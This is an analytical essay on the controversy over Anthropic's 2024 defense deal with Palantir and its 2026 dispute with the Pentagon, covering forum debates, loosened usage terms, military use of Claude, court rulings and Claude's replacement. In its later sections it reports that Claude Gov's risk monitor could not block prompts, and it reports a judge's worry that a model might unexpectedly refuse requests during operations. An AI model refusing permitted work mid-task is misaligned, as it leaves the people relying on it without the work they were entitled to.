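In the most emotional reply, a commenter wrote that anyone involved in the project might end up with "the blood of millions of people" on their hands. The commenter argued that by making such work respectable, Anthropic would weaken the inhibitions of engineers in San Francisco, who would eventually sell the best surveillance tools to dictators. As precedents, the commenter said that Mark Zuckerberg had basically ignored a genocide in Myanmar that Facebook had enabled, and that Saudi Arabia had executed people for social media posts found with Western software. The commenter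 accepted that existential risk might matter more than genocide, but said that people who had done this work might lose the motivation to reduce that risk.

"Millions" is a wild extrapolation from a deal about document analysis. The claim about inhibitions is more plausible, and is one of the few objections that apply to Anthropic more than to its competitors. An engineer with scruples about military work probably wouldn't reconsider them because Palantir took a military contract, but might if a company with Anthropic's reputation did. However, Meta and OpenAI were also moving toward military work at the time, so Anthropic's influence would be hard to separate from theirs.

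Stephen Fowler questioned Hubinger's motives, writing that the explanation seemed "overly convenient" because Hubinger had adopted beliefs that did not put his job at risk. Fowler asked how long Hubinger had spent studying the effects of American intelligence work before deciding that this use was fine, and what future event would change his mind. As an example, Fowler imagined a pro-American despot who tortures tens of thousands of union activists and their families to death, using a list that US intelligence had compiled with Claude. Fowler later conceded that the comment's opening was too confrontational but maintained that the questions deserved answers.

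Ben Pace, himself a critic of Anthropic, objected to the demand. Pace thought it was good that employees discussed criticism publicly at all, and that asking Hubinger to do more work would discourage this. Pace also found it odd that Fowler was disgusted by this deal in particular. In Pace's view, Anthropic's leaders were getting rich by building machines that might kill everyone, without debating their most serious critics. Pace considered working with the US military far less risky. Fowler replied that Hubinger's post had defended only one part of Anthropic's work, and that LessWrong should hold arguments to a high standard no matter who made them.

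Hubinger's financial interest affects how far readers should rely on his word, for instance about how open Anthropic had been internally. It does not make his argument wrong, and a regular critic of Anthropic had reached the same conclusion. Anthropic also saw his post before he published it, and an employee who disliked the deal would have had more to lose by posting than he did. Fowler asked the most useful question in the exchange, which was what would change Hubinger's mind, because answering it would require him to explain the limits of what he considered "definitely fine".

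### Intended and unintended harm

The EA Forum user who complained about Amazon's hardware also wrote that AI systems were already helping armies generate targets faster than humans could, and that Palantir's technology probably let police forces avoid responsibility for racist policing. The user argued that by joining this business, Anthropic had revealed that its idea of safety covered only "unintended harm" and not harm in general.

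Suppose an army bombs the houses on a list that an AI model helped to compile. If the model invented one of the names, the army kills a family that nobody meant to kill. Alignment research could prevent that error, but it does nothing for the people the army meant to kill, who die even when the software works as its users wanted. Engineers often use "safe" in this limited sense. They call a rifle safe if it doesn't go off when someone drops it, which doesn't imply that its manufacturer opposes violence.

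The user's claim misdescribes Anthropic. The company's policy prohibited weapons and disinformation, which are intended harms, and Amodei had warned for years about people using AI to misuse biology. Anthropic does try to prevent some intended harms, but its treatment of them depends on who the customer is. It would refuse to help a private customer study people without their consent, but it allowed selected government agencies to do so abroad if the law authorized it. The disagreement is over how much a democratic government's legal authority should count as a reason to help it do things that Anthropic would not help anyone else do.

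In *Department of War*, an EA Forum thread about the Pentagon's 2026 attack on Anthropic, a commenter warned the company's admirers not to deceive themselves. The commenter wrote that Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because the technology was not yet reliable, not on principle. That objection is about unintended harm. The same commenter thought Anthropic's stand against mass domestic surveillance did seem principled, and surveillance that works perfectly is an intended harm. Anthropic was therefore willing to refuse its own government over both kinds of harm, at least when the surveillance targeted Americans.

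People outside the United States noticed that last condition. A LessWrong commenter wrote that a company hoping to benefit humanity should treat all people alike and give its home country no special protection. The commenter also feared that governments and companies would use researchers' alignment tools to align AI to themselves. If so, progress against unintended harm makes intended harm easier, because an obedient system is more useful than an erratic one to someone with bad intentions.

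A long essay posted on the EA Forum in 2025 used the Palantir deal to help argue that Anthropic had never put safety first. Its author defined safety as limiting a system's potential for harm, and said a company committed to safety should not build systems used to kill people. The deal looks bad almost automatically under that definition, so the essay will mainly persuade people who already accept it. The author admitted that the analysis was not balanced. The author also wrote that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had never committed to withholding its models from military or warfare uses, which overlooks Anthropic's 2023 ban on weapons and battlefield management. The essay asked whether Amazon would have invested another $4 billion later in November 2024 if Anthropic had refused to serve the military through AWS, but the author had no evidence that the investment depended on it.

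In another EA Forum discussion, two people disagreed about whether Anthropic should cut its ties with Palantir. One thought that doing so would barely change when very powerful AI arrived, and doubted that it would decide whether the United States became a "soft dictatorship" under Trump. The other replied that close ties between AI companies and the national security state could matter enormously if such AI arrived during Trump's presidency. This person argued that those ties would speed up the arms race and make it more likely that someone would use AI to establish a lasting dictatorship.

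This reply answers Hubinger better than most of those he received on LessWrong because it starts from his priorities. A dictatorship that AI made permanent would be an existential catastrophe even if every system did exactly what its owners wanted, so preventing one is part of the main task of AI safety, not an extra cause added to it. Neither person showed how much a single contract for intelligence and defense software would add to that danger.

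## How the criticism fared in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, critics and defenders of the Palantir deal had to guess where it would lead. By early 2026, the military was using Claude in a war, and Anthropic was suing the Pentagon. The lawsuit revealed details of Anthropic's terms that are directly relevant to both sides' arguments.

### From document analysis to military operations

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers, in March 2025, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The next month, Anthropic joined FedStart, a Palantir program that helps other software companies reach government customers.

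In July 2025 Anthropic announced a two-year agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes fine-tuned on Defense Department data. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed similar agreements. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which The Intercept had sued to obtain. The companies agreed to build tools that would "improve military advantage", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The government had heavily redacted many of the pages, and in September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for Anthropic's contract for classified networks.

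This went well beyond the document preparation described in the 2024 press release, but military use seems to have begun early. The federal appeals court in Washington wrote in April 2026 that the Pentagon started using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That phrase could cover something as limited as a headquarters summarizing its reports. But Hubinger had defended only intelligence analysis, so his defense may have been too narrow for the deal almost from the start.

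On January 3, 2026, US special forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that they used Claude during the raid through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. What Claude did remains unclear. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) cites a senior official who said that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether the raid involved Claude. The question alarmed the Pentagon, though Anthropic denied that it was a complaint. Lin found nothing in the record showing whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's competence, and noted that Amodei told the Pentagon Anthropic had no objection.

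The evidence about Iran is firmer. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the Pentagon would need more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations there. Futurism, which had mocked the deal in 2024, relayed two newspaper reports in *Killer Claude*. The Washington Post's sources said that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which had included Claude since 2024, was producing coordinates for missile strikes and ranking them by importance. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military was using Claude to select targets.

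Neither report, as Futurism relayed it, distinguishes what Claude did from what the other software in Maven did. According to Startmag's *The Pentagon drops Anthropic and puts Palantir in difficulty*, Reuters could not confirm that the military used Maven in Venezuela or Iran. Scientific American concluded that Claude summarized information for the Pentagon but "can't pull a trigger".

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, also denied that AI picks the targets. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reported an October television interview in which he described targeting as a process. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can do it in four hours with AI. He was talking about AI in general, since the Pentagon had dropped Claude by then.

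The figures are less reassuring than Sankar meant them to be. If the 50 planners worked ordinary weeks, each strike used to get about four hours of human work. It now gets about 14 seconds, unless someone else reviews the plan afterwards. In 2024 the companies had promised that officials would keep their decision-making authority, but 14 seconds per strike gives an official little time to use it.

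### Which limits Anthropic loosened

In June 2024 Anthropic had told governments that, apart from foreign intelligence analysis, its restrictions would stay in place. An employee repeated this on LessWrong to reassure critics of the Palantir deal. Lin described a looser policy for the Pentagon, which was in force by January 2026:

| Use | Terms of June 2024 | Pentagon terms by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
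| Foreign intelligence analysis | Allowed | Allowed |
| Intelligence collection | Not mentioned | Some kinds allowed |
| Cyber operations | "Malicious" ones banned | Offensive ones allowed |
| Weapons | Design and use banned | Lethal autonomous warfare banned; other terms not public |
| Surveillance at home | Domestic surveillance banned | Mass surveillance of Americans banned; other terms not public |
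| Disinformation and censorship | Banned | Not public |

The clearest change is on cyber operations. Anthropic could reply that a legally authorized attack is not "malicious", but on that reading its 2024 ban never stopped an agency from doing anything it could legally do.

Anthropic loosened its restrictions further after the Pentagon demanded in fall 2025 that it remove all of them. It agreed to drop most but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In his statement of February 26, 2026, Amodei listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations as existing uses of Claude. Of these, the June 2024 exception covered only intelligence analysis. Operational planning also comes close to battlefield management, which Anthropic's general policy prohibited in 2024.

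Amodei's position on weapons had also changed. He called partially autonomous weapons vital to defending democracy, thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too, and offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the technology more reliable. That offer is hard to reconcile with the spirit of a ban on designing weapons.

The public learned from Amodei's list that the work had widened, but not when Anthropic had allowed each use. Lin's order doesn't date the changes either, so they could have come at any time between June 2024 and January 2026. It is also unclear whether Anthropic kept the bans on disinformation and censorship, which the LessWrong skeptic had asked about. However, the reports about Venezuela and Iran do not describe surveillance of Americans or a weapon that Claude fired without a human.

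The commenter who predicted that Anthropic's usage policies would not last was therefore right about most of them. The skeptics who said that Anthropic could not check how agencies used Claude were also right. Lin wrote that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce its policy by technical means. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

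Even full compliance with the two remaining limits would not address much of what worried people in 2024. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, pointed Scientific American to Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that reportedly generate long lists of targets for a human to approve. Because a person approves each list, such systems fall outside a narrow definition of autonomous weapons. Asaro thought they still automate targeting, and that an army relying on them may not check carefully whether each target is valid or lawful.

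### The refusal of "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon started over GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform for military staff. During talks in fall 2025, officials told Anthropic to accept a clause that would let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put such a clause into every contract for AI services.

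Lin summarized the emails that Amodei exchanged over three months with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. In them, Amodei argued that Congress had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* went further, arguing that "all lawful use" permits almost anything because there are essentially no federal laws on military AI. That is a little overstated, since the Constitution and the laws of war still apply, but neither specifies how much purchased data a contractor's AI system may search.

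At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry in the national interest. Amodei answered on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

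The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

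Anthropic kept two limits when keeping them was expensive, which counts against the 2024 claim that its safeguards were only for show. Platformer reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all accepted the Pentagon's standard. But the episode also damaged the best argument for the deal, which was its defenders' hope that a cautious supplier would bring its restrictions into the government along with its model. When those restrictions got in the way, the government turned to suppliers that had agreed to go without them.

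### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. On August 27, 2026, in San Francisco, Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing, and had exceeded its authority under the supply-chain risk law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system.

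Michael had written in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government backed away from the claim. Critics had faulted the deal for this lack of control, which Anthropic now used in its defense.

But the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic on September 25, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Judge Gregory Katsas's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but a model can still refuse a request because of its training. The ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts from the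 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, so the worry is reasonable. Testing before deployment would address it more directly than a blacklist, though.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), she thought the law was about hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

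Both courts were judging the government's conduct. Whether Anthropic had kept faith with the public since 2024 was not before them.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had authorized for classified settings. Fortune (2026) quoted Michael describing a "whoa moment" when the department's leaders realized how much they depended on one software company. A source told Reuters that Palantir had to find another model and rebuild parts of Maven (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026).

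The six months ran out at the end of August. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), so the military was still using Claude for some classified work after the deadline. He said that Maven had switched months earlier and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of September. On October 11 Sankar, who like Michael had reason to make the change sound easy, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, without any effect on operations.

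The Pentagon needed roughly half a year to do most of the switching from Claude, and it had several competitors to choose from. This suggests that any military advantage Claude gave the United States was temporary.

The break with the government was also incomplete. Lin cited April news reports that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity.

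### How opinion divided

Some observers took the dispute as evidence that Anthropic meant what it said. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), published by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights a week before the refusal, called the feud a test of whether AI could be deployed responsibly at all. The center said Anthropic's belief in guardrails went beyond "media soundbites" and warned that punishing the company would teach the industry that responsibility is a liability. It based its view of Anthropic's sincerity mainly on how the company trains Claude, which is weak evidence of how it chooses its customers.

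Platformer, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, supported the refusal but called the company "not a perfect protagonist". Anthropic had pursued military contracts aggressively, even after Trump's reelection. On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, it had also dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless proven safety measures were already in place. This may damage Anthropic's safety branding more than the Palantir deal, though the two are unrelated, because the company had always defined safety mainly as preventing catastrophe, which was the purpose of the promise.

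Scientific American asked whether "safety first" was still a coherent identity for a company whose model was being used in classified military operations. It argued that analysis becomes harder to separate from targeting as Claude improves, because the skills that let it coordinate agents on a software project also let it map an insurgent group's supply chain. This objection is better than most from 2024 because it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith.

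In *A Cookie for Dario?*, Anil Dash (2026) welcomed Anthropic's refusal but called it the least anyone should expect, and thought it was almost an easy business decision. Dash reasoned that selling directly to the Pentagon is tedious, that Anthropic's customers are mostly companies, and that its employees and admirers like working with the AI company that "doesn't suck".

The size of the contract, which Dash did not mention, supports this view. It was worth at most $200 million, and investors had just valued Anthropic at $380 billion. But the designation was a much bigger threat than losing the contract. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and Hegseth had threatened to impose it before Amodei refused. Dash was also too generous in describing this as a refusal to enable war crimes. Amodei's refusal was much narrower, and he said that Anthropic had never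 objected to a particular military operation.

Gebru remained hostile to Anthropic. In a post from her Mastodon account, which another server had copied by March 2026, she defended her earlier remark that "Bernie's job seems to be lobbying for Anthropic", which was about a video on AI and privacy by Senator Bernie Sanders. She agreed that privacy was a real problem but blamed what she called a "corporate psyop". The post shows that she still distrusted Anthropic's public image, but it doesn't mention the Pentagon, so it doesn't show what she thought of the refusal.

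Other critics attacked Anthropic for being too scrupulous. Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal", meaning betrayal of the troops. Karp had already argued that the Pentagon should have wide license to use such products. In October his colleague Sankar blamed much of the fear of AI on effective altruism, which he called a "doomsday cult", as Stan reported. Gebru had been criticizing the same movement for years from an opposing position.

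The serious version of this complaint is that voters choose the president, whose appointees run the military, so a software company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Hegseth called Anthropic's limits an attempt to "seize veto power". But the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. The limits could work like a veto only while the Pentagon had no other model for classified work. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute.
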